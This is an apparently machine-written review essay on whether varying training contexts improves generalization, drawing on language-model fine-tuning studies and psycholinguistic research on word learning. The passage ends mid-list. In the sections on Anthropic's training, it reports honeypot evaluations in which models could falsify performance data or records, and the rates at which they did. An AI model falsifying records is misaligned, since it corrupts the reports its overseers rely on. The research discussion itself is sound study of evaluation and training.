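# Does varying the contexts of training examples make learned facts, values and behaviours generalize more robustly?

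## What is varied, what is repeated, and what counts as robust

Contextual diversity is the number, or the dissimilarity, of the contexts in which a learner meets the same item. The term comes from research on how people recognise words, and *Diversity of narrative context disrupts the early stage of learning* (Hulme, Begum and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean simply the number of different contexts in which a word occurs. The idea also applies outside language. A tennis player, for example, can practise a hundred serves from one spot or from all over the court. *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) reviews studies of varied practice in many fields and concludes that it tends to make early learning harder and later performance more general. It also notes that researchers in each field keep rediscovering the principle under a new name, such as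 "desirable difficulties" or "variability of practice".

Language models, a newer case, are neural networks that predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Their knowledge and habits are stored in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers would like a fact from one document to be available in any conversation, and a rule of conduct learned in chat to hold when the model operates software on its own. Varying the contexts of the training examples is an obvious way to try to achieve both. Whether it works depends on what varies, what else changes with it, and how the result is tested.

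### One fact and one rule, 24 times each

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) uses several hundred invented facts, so that a model could not have learned them before the experiment. One of them is "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." Suppose a model is trained on this fact 24 times. It could see 24 identical copies of an encyclopaedia entry, or see the fact once in each of 24 contexts, such as the entry, a chemistry tutor's answer, a warehouse safety notice and a story about a ruined shipment. The exposure count, which is the total number of times the model sees the item, is 24 in both cases. The contextual diversity, which is the number of different contexts the item appears in, is 1 in the first case and 24 in the second.

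The same contrast applies to a behaviour, such as not falsifying records. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained its Claude models on scenarios of roughly this sort. In one, an assistant could alter performance data to its own advantage but declines, partly because that would be falsification. A developer could train a model on that transcript 24 times, or on 24 different transcripts about a hospital log, a tax ledger, a ship's maintenance history and other records. Exposures are harder to count here than with the metal, because the 24 transcripts share a rule rather than a sentence, and someone has to decide which transcripts are instances of that rule.

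Exposure count and contextual diversity often increase together. A developer who starts with one text and adds 23 reworded versions raises both from 1 to 24, and any improvement could come from either. A clean comparison keeps the exposure count fixed. *Spacing effect improves generalization in biological and artificial systems* gave every group of fruit flies five trials with an odour and a shock, and changed only whether the odour's flow rate stayed constant or varied from trial to trial. Varying the flow rate improved generalized memory, but varying the strength of the shock did not, so the benefit depended on what was varied.

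The 24 exposures can also fall at different stages of a model's training, and a finding from one stage may not hold at another. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large text collection. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some developers also use synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the examples are machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text and convey chosen facts or values. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, while Kutasov and colleagues used documents, chat transcripts and reinforcement learning in turn.

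### The kinds of variation

Six kinds of variation recur in the evidence. The examples below are illustrations.

| What varies | The metal | The records |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same entry in other words | The same refusal in other words |
| Order and position | The melting point opens the text, or closes it | The request to alter the log comes first, or after pages of routine work |
| Register or format | Textbook, news report, chat | Chat reply, staff memo, short story |
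| Task | State the melting point, choose a container, plan a shipment | Refuse to alter a log, advise a colleague who is tempted to, audit a ledger |
| Situation | Laboratory, warehouse, customs office | Hospital, shipyard, charity; with or without software tools to hand |
| Reasons given | Different accounts of why the metal behaves this way | Patients rely on the log; the law requires it; colleagues need to trust it |

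Register here means a style of language tied to a kind of situation. The categories overlap, since turning an encyclopaedia entry into a chat changes the wording and often the task. But researchers can vary some of them separately. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built artificial sequences in which a "fact" is a pair of tokens and a "context" is a template that supplies the tokens around the pair. Their ten templates could differ in the statistics of the surrounding tokens, in the positions of the fact, or in both. When all the templates put facts in the same positions, small models learned where facts belong at nearly the same speed at every level of diversity. When the positions differed, the lowest levels of diversity severely slowed or prevented that learning.

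Format can matter even when the content stays the same. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gave models invented facts as single sentences, then as news articles and policy documents. Qwen3-8B accepted the facts without attributing them to the prompt in 77% of cases when they were sentences and about 40% when they were documents, until further training closed most of the gap. Because the facts were in the model's prompt and not in its weights, the result shows how a model treats a format but gives little evidence about how it learns from one.

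Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments provide the cleanest manipulation of situation. They left the user's request in ordinary chat exercises unchanged, but added longer, more varied background instructions and definitions of software tools that were of no use for the request.

Two sets with the same number of contexts can differ in how varied they are, as with 24 rewordings of the encyclopaedia entry and 24 documents of different types. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning on paraphrases of a text with fine-tuning on documents of many types, and attributed much of the better generalization to the diversity of the documents. There is little evidence for ranking the kinds of variation. *The role of variability* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2022) reported that the more than 150 studies in the Raviv review dealt with at least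 four kinds of variability, and that nobody had compared the four directly.

One of those four is scheduling, which is easy to mistake for variety. A learner can meet the same 24 contexts in blocks or thoroughly mixed. *Variability of Practice, Information Processing, and Decision Making*, a commentary on motor-skill research, argues that if two groups practise the same variations of a skill in different orders, the difference between them is evidence about order.

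### Four tests of robustness

A claim that learning is robust should specify the change it is supposed to withstand. Test cases are in-distribution if they resemble the training examples and out-of-distribution if they differ in a stated respect, though the difference can be quite small. In the experiments by Behnia and colleagues, the model has been trained on every fact and every template before the test, and an out-of-distribution case combines a fact and a template that never appeared together in training.

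The mildest test changes only the wording. A model that has learned the sentence about Zorvathine should be able to answer questions about what happens to the metal below −10 °C, however they are phrased. This takes more than reciting the training sentence, and researchers call answering a new question from a fact stored in the model's weights "knowledge extraction". For the behaviour, the test rewords a familiar request to change a familiar log.

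New use is a harder test. For example, a model might be asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. To answer, it has to combine the invented fact that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C with its existing knowledge that liquid nitrogen is far colder than that. O'Neill and colleagues grade such answers in two ways. Lenient grading accepts a reply that merely states the melting rule, while strict grading requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. A model that scores well only under lenient grading can repeat the fact but can't yet do much with it. For record-keeping, an equivalent test might be drafting an audit procedure, where the model has to apply the rule even though no one is asking for anything improper.

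The third test changes the situation. Slocum and colleagues used documents to teach a model that cakes bake at 450 °F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven. For behaviours, researchers usually use honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, then put the model itself in a dilemma, with tools and a motive to misbehave. The role, the format and the stakes all changed at once, which makes the test demanding but also makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

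The last test is whether a fact or habit that holds up at first also survives later training, such as another round of fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning after their earlier training and tracked whether the good behaviour lasted.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Slocum and colleagues also count resistance to argument and the model's internal representations as signs of real belief. They trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that asserted it.

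### Why variety might help: eliminating accidental cues

An accidental cue is a feature that happens to accompany the correct answer or behaviour in training but is not the reason for it. Suppose the only transcript about falsified records also contains an email from the compliance department. A model that sees 24 copies of it could learn to leave records alone in general, or only when compliance has written, because both rules fit every copy.

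A toy model makes the argument precise. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are made up. Suppose there are 1,000 accidental cues, and each appears in any given context with probability 0.5, independently of the other cues and of the other contexts. Suppose also that the learner drops a cue for good the first time the cue is missing. The expected number of cues present in every one of *k* contexts is then

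1,000 × 0.5^*k*

which gives 500 for one context, about 31 for five and about 1 for ten. Twenty-four copies of a single context still leave 500, because each copy contains whatever the first one did. (An expected number of 1 is not quite success, either. The chance that every cue has gone after ten contexts is about 38%, and it takes fifteen contexts to push that to 97%.)

*Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) gives a more general version for a child learning what a word means. If the child infers some incidental meaning with probability *a* each time the word comes up, that meaning remains a candidate after *t* exposures with probability *a*^*t*. More common cues therefore take longer to rule out. A cue that appears in nine contexts out of ten has about an 8% chance of surviving 24 of them, and one that appears in 99 out of 100 has a 79% chance. People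 seem to do something similar. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which adults and infants match words to objects by combining situations that are each ambiguous. They may do it less thoroughly than the ideal learner, for instance by keeping a single guess until it fails.

In this model, if *a* is 1, then *a*^*t* is 1 for every *t*, so no amount of variety removes the cue. Blythe and colleagues connect this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's remark that whoever points to a rabbit also points to the undetached parts of a rabbit. The same problem arises in training if all 24 record-keeping transcripts are chats, or if one generator wrote all of them in the same earnest tone. The chat format or the earnest tone then accompanies the right behaviour every time, and adding a thousand more transcripts from the same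 generator would remove neither cue.

Similar contexts cause a weaker form of the same problem. Suppose the 24 transcripts come in six batches of four, with the same cues throughout each batch. They then remove only as many cues as six independent contexts would, leaving about 16 of the 1,000, whereas 24 independent contexts would almost certainly remove them all.

The toy model's most generous assumption is probably that the learner rules out a cue the first time it is absent. Real training does not do this. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied how many training environments simple linear classifiers need on idealised data. Their algorithm, designed to discard features whose behaviour shifts between environments, needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. The toy model scales the same way,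 since ten is roughly the base-2 logarithm of 1,000. Ordinary training, which minimises average error, can need a number that grows in direct proportion to the number of spurious dimensions. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and 1,000 environments or fewer, in some cases it does no better than chance once the misleading features reverse. Language models are not linear classifiers, but they mostly learn by reducing average error, so ten contexts for 1,000 cues looks optimistic for them.

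Cue elimination is only one possible explanation of why variety helps. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics lists two others. A varied sample may represent the world better, including its unusual cases, and varied practice may force a learner to reconstruct a memory each time instead of relying on the last attempt. Either could make variety useful even where there are no misleading cues to remove.

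### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Length is the easiest difference to overlook. Twenty-four documents of different types will usually contain more text than 24 copies of one sentence, so a fair comparison has to match total tokens as well as the number of examples. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons after cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts and found similar results. This rules out the number of transcripts as the explanation, but cutting the datasets this way does not equalise total tokens, because transcripts vary in length.

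Training steps (updates to the weights) need matching too, and comparing runs at a single step count may not be enough. Behnia and colleagues gave every run 30,000 iterations and measured along the way. The high-diversity models did worse at first on facts in unseen templates but later overtook the others, so an experimenter who stopped at an early checkpoint would have reported the opposite ranking. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether their repeated-statement training was too short by extending it from 24 steps to 192, and saw no consistent gain on questions that required using the fact. They acknowledge that they did not control for how far the weights moved. Twenty-four steps on one repeated sentence move the weights further than 24 steps spread over varied examples, and larger movements tend to cause more forgetting. Some of the apparent benefit of variety for later retention may therefore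 come from smaller updates.

The quality of the responses can affect trained behaviour much more than other features of the dataset do. Kutasov and colleagues built their advice dataset in several steps, and in the last one a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Models trained on the full dataset misbehaved in about 1% of honeypot tests, compared with 19% for models trained without the final rewrite. The users' dilemmas could be just as varied in both versions. Comparing a diverse dataset of polished responses with a narrow dataset of rough ones therefore doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of response quality.

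Rewriting can also add new content. A paraphrase of the Zorvathine sentence should add nothing to it, but a "varied" example that describes a container melting in the cold also states a conclusion that follows from the fact. The 24 varied examples in O'Neill and colleagues' main experiment include such consequences, along with contrasts between the invented fact and ordinary knowledge. So they ran another version with only recall questions and restatements, and most of the advantage over plain repetition remained. Variation is harder to separate from new content when teaching values, because each new reason for leaving records alone is itself new content, so an experiment that varies the reasons also teaches more of them.

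Generalization can also look more robust than it is when training examples resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios built like their honeypots lowered misbehaviour on the honeypots but not on separate, broader audits. Varying the contexts increases this risk, because 24 different contexts have 24 chances to include one similar to a test case, while 24 copies of a single context have only one. A varied training set can therefore score better simply because one of its examples happens to resemble a test item. To rule this out, an experimenter has to check how similar the closest training example is to each test item.

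## Why words met in many contexts are recognised faster

Before large language models existed, psychologists were comparing how exposure count and contextual diversity affect word recognition. An adult reader has met *table* thousands of times and *crampon* perhaps a handful of times, and recognises *table* faster. Common words also appear in more contexts than rare ones, so either difference could explain why they are recognised faster. For decades, theories of reading attributed the advantage to the number of encounters.

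Most of the evidence comes from two timed tasks. In word naming, participants read a word on a screen aloud as quickly as possible. In lexical decision, they see a string of letters and press one of two buttons to indicate whether it is a real word (such as *crampon*) or not (such as *crampor*). Neither task requires participants to know what the word means, so a fast response shows that someone recognises the word easily, but not that they could use it in a new sentence.

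### Counting documents instead of occurrences

Adelman, Brown and Quesada (2006), in *Contextual Diversity, Not Word Frequency, Determines Word-Naming and Lexical Decision Times*, tested the two explanations against each other on six existing sets of response times. Four sets covered the same 2,820 one-syllable words, with naming and lexical decision times from both younger and older adults. The other two covered a broader selection of 40,481 words, with times for both tasks from young adults.

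Nobody knows how often, or where, those participants had met each word, so both were estimated from three large and quite different text collections, or corpora. A word's frequency is the number of times it occurs in a corpus, which stands in for how often participants had met it. Its contextual diversity is the number of documents that contain it, however often it occurs in each.

| Corpus | Contents | Documents | Average length |
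|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | American texts from 15 genres | 500 | 2,030 words |
| TASA, 12th-grade portion | Texts that American school students are likely to read | 28,882 | 286 words |
| British National Corpus, written portion | Pamphlets, book chapters, whole newspaper issues | 3,144 | 26,892 words |

Pairing each of six datasets with each of three corpora gave 18 analyses. Each analysis controlled for other features that affect speed, such as a word's length, the number of similarly spelled words and, for naming, its opening sound. It then measured how much of the variation in response times each count explained beyond what the other already explained. Document count had a unique effect in all 18 analyses, and words found in more documents always got faster responses. Frequency had a unique effect in only six, and in all six the more frequent words got *slower* responses.

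Despite the slowing, it is safer to conclude that extra occurrences of a word within the same documents brought no detectable benefit than that they did harm. These six effects compare words that occur in the same number of documents, and the number of occurrences is so closely correlated with the number of documents that a small negative effect of one may just be a correction for the other.

The overlap also limits how much document count can add. For young adults' naming times and the TASA corpus, frequency alone explained 6.7% of the variation and document count alone explained 6.8%. The gap was widest for lexical decision with the British National Corpus, where frequency explained 32.6% of the variation for young adults and document count explained 37.8%. Across the 18 analyses, document count's unique contribution ranged from 0.09 to 5.69 percentage points, while frequency's never exceeded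 0.48.

Among words with the same frequency, people still responded faster to those that appeared in more documents, whereas among words with the same document count, frequency made little or no difference. Words with several meanings, or with abstract ones, might appear in more documents, but document count still had an effect in an analysis of 1,812 words that controlled for ambiguity, concreteness and ease of imagining. The main analyses used logarithms, but power functions fit response times better. With power functions, document count still predicted response times better than frequency did in 17 of 18 cases.

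### A better count of the same thing?

Document count might predict recognition speed better than word frequency only because it is a steadier estimate of how common a word is in the language at large. If so, the contexts themselves would not explain the faster recognition. A corpus is only a sample of what people read, and one document can badly distort a word's frequency but has much less effect on its document count. In a collection of subtitles from 8,388 films, *creasy* and *measly* each occur 63 times, but every *creasy* comes from a single film about a man named John Creasy, while *measly* appears in 59 films.

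In the subtitle data, names account for some of document count's advantage over word frequency. Among one-syllable words, document count explains 1.6 percentage points more of the variation in lexical decision times than frequency does, but only 0.4 points more when words that are mostly names are excluded. Across words of all lengths, the advantage stays at about 0.6 points after the same exclusion.

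Adelman and colleagues credit the psychologist David Balota with pointing out the problem. To test whether document count is a better gauge of word frequency than the frequency count itself, they split each corpus at random into two halves, 100 times, and used each count from one half to predict word frequencies in the other. Document count predicted slightly worse in all three corpora, with correlations of .7798 against .7816 for the frequency count in Brown, .9333 against .9340 in TASA and .9553 against .9721 in the British National Corpus.

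This is good evidence against chance clumping within a corpus. It is weaker evidence on whether either count matches what the participants had read, because the same compilers chose the texts in both halves. When one corpus was used to predict frequencies in another, document count was the better predictor in three of six pairings, which is inconclusive. Clumping is partly a stable property of words, since a word concentrated in a few documents in one corpus tends to be concentrated in the others, with correlations between .36 and .49.

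*Does narrator variability facilitate incidental word learning in the classroom?* cites work by Vergara-Martínez and colleagues on the N400, an electrical brain response associated with processing a word's meaning. The N400 is larger for rare words than for frequent ones, but larger for words of high contextual diversity than for words of low diversity. If document count were only a more accurate measure of frequency, words of high diversity should produce a smaller N400.

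### Likely need, and why the result troubled theories of reading

Adelman and colleagues borrow their explanation from the rational analysis of memory, which the psychologist John Anderson and others developed. It starts from the idea that a good memory gives the quickest access to whatever a person is most likely to need next. Suppose two words each occur 60 times in 10,000 documents, but one appears in 60 documents and the other in only 3. Someone who opens another document of the same sort has a 0.6% chance of needing the first word and a 0.03% chance of needing the second. The words have the same frequency, but their document counts reflect this twentyfold difference in likely need.

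Recency is a rival explanation, because people are more likely to have recently seen a word that appears in many contexts. It probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. When experimenters repeated words shortly before testing them, so that all the words were recent, the apparent frequency effect shrank but did not disappear.

Most theories of reading at the time assumed that each exposure to a word makes it faster to recognise. Connectionist models are neural networks that learn to process written words, and each encounter with a word strengthens the connections that handle it. In other models, the mind holds a dictionary whose frequent entries are either easier to trigger or searched first. A dictionary model could use the number of contexts instead of the number of exposures, but Adelman and colleagues object that it would then have to keep information about contexts in a store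 meant only for spellings or sounds.

A learning model needs a deeper change, so that it learns less from a word's tenth occurrence in one document than from its first occurrence in a new document. This had some precedent in memory research, where repetitions help more when they are separated in time and context. Under some conditions, repetitions separated in neither may not help at all.

### Letting an unfamiliar context count for more

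Jones, Johns and Recchia proposed a learning rule of this kind in *The Role of Semantic Diversity in Lexical Organization* (2012). Their semantic distinctiveness model reads a corpus one document at a time and keeps a record, for each word, of the documents in which it has appeared. When a new document arrives, the model goes through these steps for every word in it:

1. It adds together the stored records of all the words in the document, which gives a rough summary of what the document is about.
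2. It compares the summary with the word's own record. The result is a similarity, *s*, which is close to 1 if the word usually appears in this sort of document and close to 0 if it does not.
3. It converts the similarity into a strength for this encounter, *e*^(−λ*s*), where λ is a positive constant that the researchers tune.
4. It adds this strength to the word's record as a new entry. Words with larger totals should be easier to recognise.

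As a made-up example, suppose λ is 3 and a word appears in 24 documents. Nothing is stored before the first encounter, so the similarity *s* is 0 and the strength is 1. If the other 23 documents all match the word's record perfectly, each adds only about 0.05, and the total is about 2.1. If each has a similarity of 0.1 instead, it adds about 0.74, and the total is about 18. (The example holds *s* fixed across these 23 documents, but in the model it changes as the record grows.) Repetition still helps a little, but a document of an unfamiliar kind helps much more. If λ were 0, every document would add exactly 1, and the strength would equal the document count.

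On this account, a new context strengthens the word's record even when no misleading feature was present. This differs from the toy model of accidental cues, where a new context helped by removing such a feature.

The semantic distinctiveness model's fit to data is encouraging. Norman, Taylor and Rodd (2025), in *The effects of contextual diversity on lexical processing*, reviewed 145 experiments, including 20 that compared computational measures. They concluded that measures based on the distinctiveness of a word's contexts predict people's responses better than simple counts do. They also found 31 different diversity measures in use, few direct comparisons between them, and theories that rarely specify a mechanism. The model is unusual because it can be run and checked step by step.

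### Measuring how much the contexts differ

*Perjury* and *horrific* have similar scores for document count, 0.83 and 0.77 on the scale Norman and colleagues quote. But *perjury* appears mostly in discussions of legal proceedings, while *horrific* can describe almost anything unpleasant. A measure called semantic diversity reflects this difference, with scores of 1.14 for *perjury* and 1.68 for *horrific*.

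Hoffman, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2021), in *Semantic diversity is best measured with unscaled vectors*, explain and defend the measure, which they had introduced in 2013. They cut the British National Corpus into contexts of 1,000 words and tabulate how often each word occurs in each context. A technique called latent semantic analysis then compresses the table, so that a list of 300 numbers, or vector, represents each context. Contexts with related vocabulary get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. The semantic diversity of a word *w* is

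SemD(*w*) = −log(average cosine over all pairs of contexts that contain *w*)

In an invented example, *perjury* and *horrific* each appear in three contexts. The contexts for *perjury* have pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.5, so its semantic diversity (the negative base-10 logarithm of the average) is 0.30. Those for *horrific* have cosines of 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which average 0.05, so its semantic diversity is 1.30. Adding a hundred trial reports with the same average similarity would raise the document count of *perjury* but leave its semantic diversity at 0.30. Document count therefore measures the number of contexts and semantic diversity measures their dissimilarity, although the two tend to rise together in real language.

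People recognise words with high semantic diversity, meaning words that appear in very different contexts, faster than other words. This holds even after researchers account for frequency, and the advantage is greatest for rare words. But people do worse with these words when the task is to judge meaning, for instance by choosing a synonym. Hoffman and colleagues propose that such a word quickly activates some meaning, which is enough to recognise it, but that this meaning is imprecise, which hurts performance when the task requires one exact sense.

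### The dispute over what semantic diversity measures

Cevoli, Watkins and Rastle (2020), in *What is semantic diversity and why does it facilitate visual word recognition?*, rebuilt the measure of semantic diversity and found the same speed advantage in two large databases of response times. But they disputed that variation in meaning was the cause. If semantic diversity reflects variation in meaning, ambiguous words should score higher than unambiguous ones. They didn't in three sets of words from earlier studies of ambiguity, whether the ambiguous words had several related senses, such as *run*, or unrelated meanings, such as *bark*.

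Cevoli and colleagues then labelled contexts of *calf*, *mole* and *pupil* by hand, according to the word's meaning in each. Contexts with the same meaning barely clustered together, scoring between 2 and 4, compared with about 1 for random labels. When they labelled the whole corpus by subject area or type of publication, the scores were above 300. This gap exaggerates the difference, because this kind of score grows with the number of items, and the whole corpus has 44,477 contexts.

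Much of the dispute depended on whether the word vectors were weighted. Latent semantic analysis gives each of its 300 dimensions a weight, which measures how much of the original table that dimension accounts for. Cevoli and colleagues multiplied the vectors by these weights, and Hoffman and colleagues had not. In their reply, Hoffman and colleagues tested both versions against people's ratings of how closely pairs of words are related. The unweighted vectors did better on all three sets of ratings. On one set, the correlation was .72 without the weights and .65 with them. The weights gave too much influence to the first two dimensions, one of which mainly reflected how often a word occurs.

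With the unweighted version, words with more related senses did have higher semantic diversity in all three sets, though in one set this appeared only when the analysis used the exact number of senses instead of a split into few and many. Unrelated meanings still made no difference, and the formula suggests why. Suppose *bark* has two contexts about dogs and two about trees, with cosines of 0.8 within each pair and 0.05 across them. The six cosines average 0.3, and a word with one meaning would get the same average if all its contexts were moderately alike.

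Cevoli and colleagues' explanation for the speed advantage matters more for the wider question than the choice of vectors. They point out that *crampon* appears almost entirely in writing about mountaineering, so some participants may never have seen it, whereas nearly everyone has seen a word that is used across many topics. Average recognition of *crampon* will be slow simply because many participants have had little or no practice with it.

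This could produce a diversity effect even if each reader learned by pure repetition. In a hypothetical group of ten readers, each reader's ease with a word is log₁₀(1 + number of encounters), regardless of context. If all ten meet a word 10 times each, their average ease is 1.04. If one reader, a mountaineer, meets it 100 times and the others never do, the average is 0.20. The total number of encounters is 100 in both cases, but the word looks much easier when they are spread across all ten readers.

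Hoffman and colleagues think this account is plausibly part of the explanation, and note that it would also explain why diversity matters most for rare words. They add that it does not obviously explain why words met in many contexts should be *harder* in tasks about meaning. The account also makes the testable prediction that participants should differ more from one another on rare, specialised words than on rare words that appear in many contexts.

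### People, conversations and expectations as contexts

If recognition depends on how likely people are to need a word, documents may be the wrong contexts to count. *Disentangling contextual diversity* (Johns, 2021) used more than 55 billion words from Reddit to define contexts socially, through the communication patterns of hundreds of thousands of people. Measures based on how individuals used words across discussions best fit the word-processing data. Johns takes this as evidence that people's mental vocabularies are organised around communicative need. But more participants will have met a word that many people use, so the *crampon* explanation fits the finding about as well.

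*Context-sensitive word frequency* (2025) proposes that frequency still matters because people store how often a word occurs in particular kinds of context, and constantly predict what is coming next as they read. On this account, recognition depends on how likely a reader is to need the word in the present context. After "The witness was charged with", *perjury* is quite likely, and its rarity in cookery books is irrelevant. The account predicts that diversity should matter less as the context narrows the possibilities, and that plain frequency should have an effect in a type of experiment that had mostly shown effects of diversity alone. Frequency judgements, eye movements during reading and an analysis of natural texts confirmed these predictions.

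On this view, having met a word in many contexts helps most when the reader has no idea which word is coming. Naming and lexical decision tasks present words in isolation, so they may exaggerate how much contextual diversity matters in ordinary reading, although researchers have found diversity effects in sentences too.

The advantage also depends on the type of task. Norman and colleagues found a consistent advantage for high-diversity words across 85 experiments on recognising word forms. The 13 experiments on word meaning gave mixed results, with some favouring low diversity. People may also be better at remembering whether they met a word on a specific occasion if the word appears in few contexts. *The Effect of Normative Context Variability on Recognition Memory* (2003) tested theories that predict this.

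### What correlations cannot show about learning

*Contextual diversity during word learning through reading benefits generalisation of learned meanings* points out that evidence from corpora shows a correlation between contextual diversity and how people process words, but not that diversity causes the difference. Experimenters did not choose which words appeared in many contexts, and the words that did are also more frequent and tend to have more senses. Statistical controls can separate these properties only as far as researchers can measure them.

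Being easy to recognise could also be part of the reason a word appears in many contexts. Writers may choose words that come to mind easily, and so use those words across more topics.

Researchers can also learn little about the early stages of learning from familiar words. An adult may have met *horrific* hundreds of times over decades, and there is no way to recover from a corpus the order of those encounters or what the reader took from each. The same final pattern could result whether new contexts strengthen a word from the start or people first learn it in a few similar contexts and broaden their knowledge of it later. To tell these apart, researchers need to give people new words to read in varied or uniform contexts and test what they have learned.

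## What people learn about a new word from varied or uniform reading

In a word-learning experiment, researchers control how often participants see a word and in what contexts. They usually teach pseudowords, which are pronounceable invented words such as *invilled* or *ossanic*, so that no participant already knows them. Each participant learns some of the words from varied texts and the rest from uniform ones, and sees every word the same number of times. Different participants get different words in each condition, so that an easy word doesn't favour one condition. If participants then do better on the words from varied texts, the reason can't be that those words were more frequent or already familiar to more of them.

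### Variety compared with what?

In a 2008 study by Bolger and colleagues, adults read rare English words, each either in four dissimilar sentences or in one sentence shown four times. They later gave better definitions and synonyms for the words from dissimilar sentences. They also completed new sentences with those words faster, though no more accurately. The advantage appeared only when the researchers withheld definitions during training, so that readers had to work out the meaning from the sentences.

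Pagán and Nation (2019) made the same comparison in *Learning Words Via Reading* while tracking readers' eye movements. Participants learned more slowly from varied sentences than from a repeated one, but the varied sentences helped them more in a test straight afterwards, when they read the words in sentences that gave no clue to their meaning.

Both experiments compare variety with exact repetition. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) object in *Contextual diversity and anchoring* that people may stop paying attention to a sentence they have already read. A fourth reading also gives them no new clues to the word's meaning. The results could therefore show that reading something new helps, whether or not the topic changes.

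A stricter comparison uses a new text for every encounter and varies only the range of topics. Johns, Dye and Jones did this in 2016 with ten pseudowords. Each word appeared in five passages, either all on one topic or each on a different topic. Participants recognised the words from five topics faster and more accurately, but were worse at judging whether those words were close in meaning to a synonym. The same pattern occurs with familiar words that have high semantic diversity.

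### One topic or ten

In *Contextual diversity during word learning through reading benefits generalisation of learned meanings* (2022), Rebecca Norman, Rachael Hulme and others tested whether readers can use a newly learned word in an unfamiliar context, which synonym and recognition tests don't show. They asked 276 adults (239 of whom were included in the analysis) to learn eight invented verbs from ten sentences each. For four of the verbs, all the sentences were about one topic, while for the other four they covered ten different topics.

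*Invilled*, for example, stood for *accumulated*. In the one-topic version, all ten sentences were about law. Police invilled evidence, for instance, and a lawyer invilled witness statements. In the ten-topic version, the first sentence was again about law, but in later ones dust invilled under a bed, lava invilled below a volcano and a man's debts invilled until he sold his house. The two sets of sentences were similar in length and readability.

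Participants took two tests immediately afterwards. In one, they had to tell the verbs they had learned from misspellings that differed by one letter, and variety affected neither their accuracy nor their speed. In the other, they filled gaps in sentences by choosing from all eight verbs. Each verb was tested with two sentences, one on the topic used in its one-topic version and one on a topic that nobody had read about during training.

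In familiar topics, participants got 2.72 out of 4 right for one-topic verbs and 2.13 for ten-topic verbs. In new topics, they did better on ten-topic verbs (2.38) than on one-topic verbs (2.13). Kate Nation's "lexical legacy" hypothesis predicts this reversal. On that view, readers who meet a word in varied contexts learn a meaning that is less tied to any one of them.

Part of the crossover comes from how the encounters were divided. Readers met each verb ten times, either always in the same topic or once in each of ten topics. The "familiar" topic was therefore much less familiar for the ten-topic verbs than for the one-topic verbs.

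Variety also helped less than half as much in new topics as it hurt in familiar ones. Taken at face value, this means a reader would benefit overall from ten topics only if at least 70% of later uses were in new topics. That proportion may be realistic for a verb like *accumulate*, but probably not for *perjury*.

The gain is also less certain than the loss. Li and colleagues reanalysed the same data but allowed the effect of variety to differ between verbs, which the original analysis had not done. The loss in familiar topics remained statistically significant, but the gain in new topics did not (*p* = .161). Li and colleagues suggest that only some of the verbs may have benefited. With so few verbs, it is hard to know whether others would benefit.

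The sentences came from a 2018 experiment by Joseph and Nation, which did not find the crossover in children either. The children, whose average age was 10.7, learned six real but unfamiliar verbs. They did equally well whether they had read about one topic or ten, even on sentences about new topics.

### Anchoring a word before varying its contexts

Variety may help only after a reader partly understands the word. In *Anchoring and contextual variation in the early stages of incidental word learning*, Mak, Hsiao and Nation (2021) propose that learning a new word benefits from "anchoring", in which repeated encounters within one familiar topic link the word to things the reader already knows. Varied contexts can then broaden a meaning that is already fairly stable.

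The idea came from a result that favoured uniform reading. In Mak and colleagues' first experiment, 40 adults read ten pseudowords in six passages each. *Ossanic*, which stood for *mendacious*, appeared either in six passages about Donald Trump or in one passage on each of six subjects, including North Korea and childhood memory. The researchers presented the passages as part of an English test for non-native speakers and did not ask anyone to learn the words.

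Participants recognised 94.4% of the one-topic words and 89.3% of the six-topic words. They were also better at judging whether one-topic words were related in meaning to ordinary English words. In a third test, they saw a new word with one letter changed, such as *ossamic* instead of *ossanic*, for a twentieth of a second and had to say whether the fifth letter was M or N. Someone who has learned *ossanic* well tends to report an N. Participants made more of these errors with one-topic words, which suggests that they had learned those spellings better.

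The recognition result contradicts that of Johns, Dye and Jones, whose design was very similar. Mak and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains the difference. Their passages covered subjects that British students knew, whereas the earlier ones covered subjects such as Moore's law and an Indian writer. On this explanation, six passages about one subject would give readers plenty to connect a new word with only if the subject was familiar.

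Mak and colleagues also simulated the process, using a network for each word and condition. It works as follows:

1. Each word in the passages becomes a node, and words that occur in the same passage get a link. The link is stronger if they occur together more often.
2. The simulation puts some activation on the new word. At each time step, every node keeps a fixed share of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours.
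3. The activation left on the new word at the end stands for how easily a reader would recognise it.

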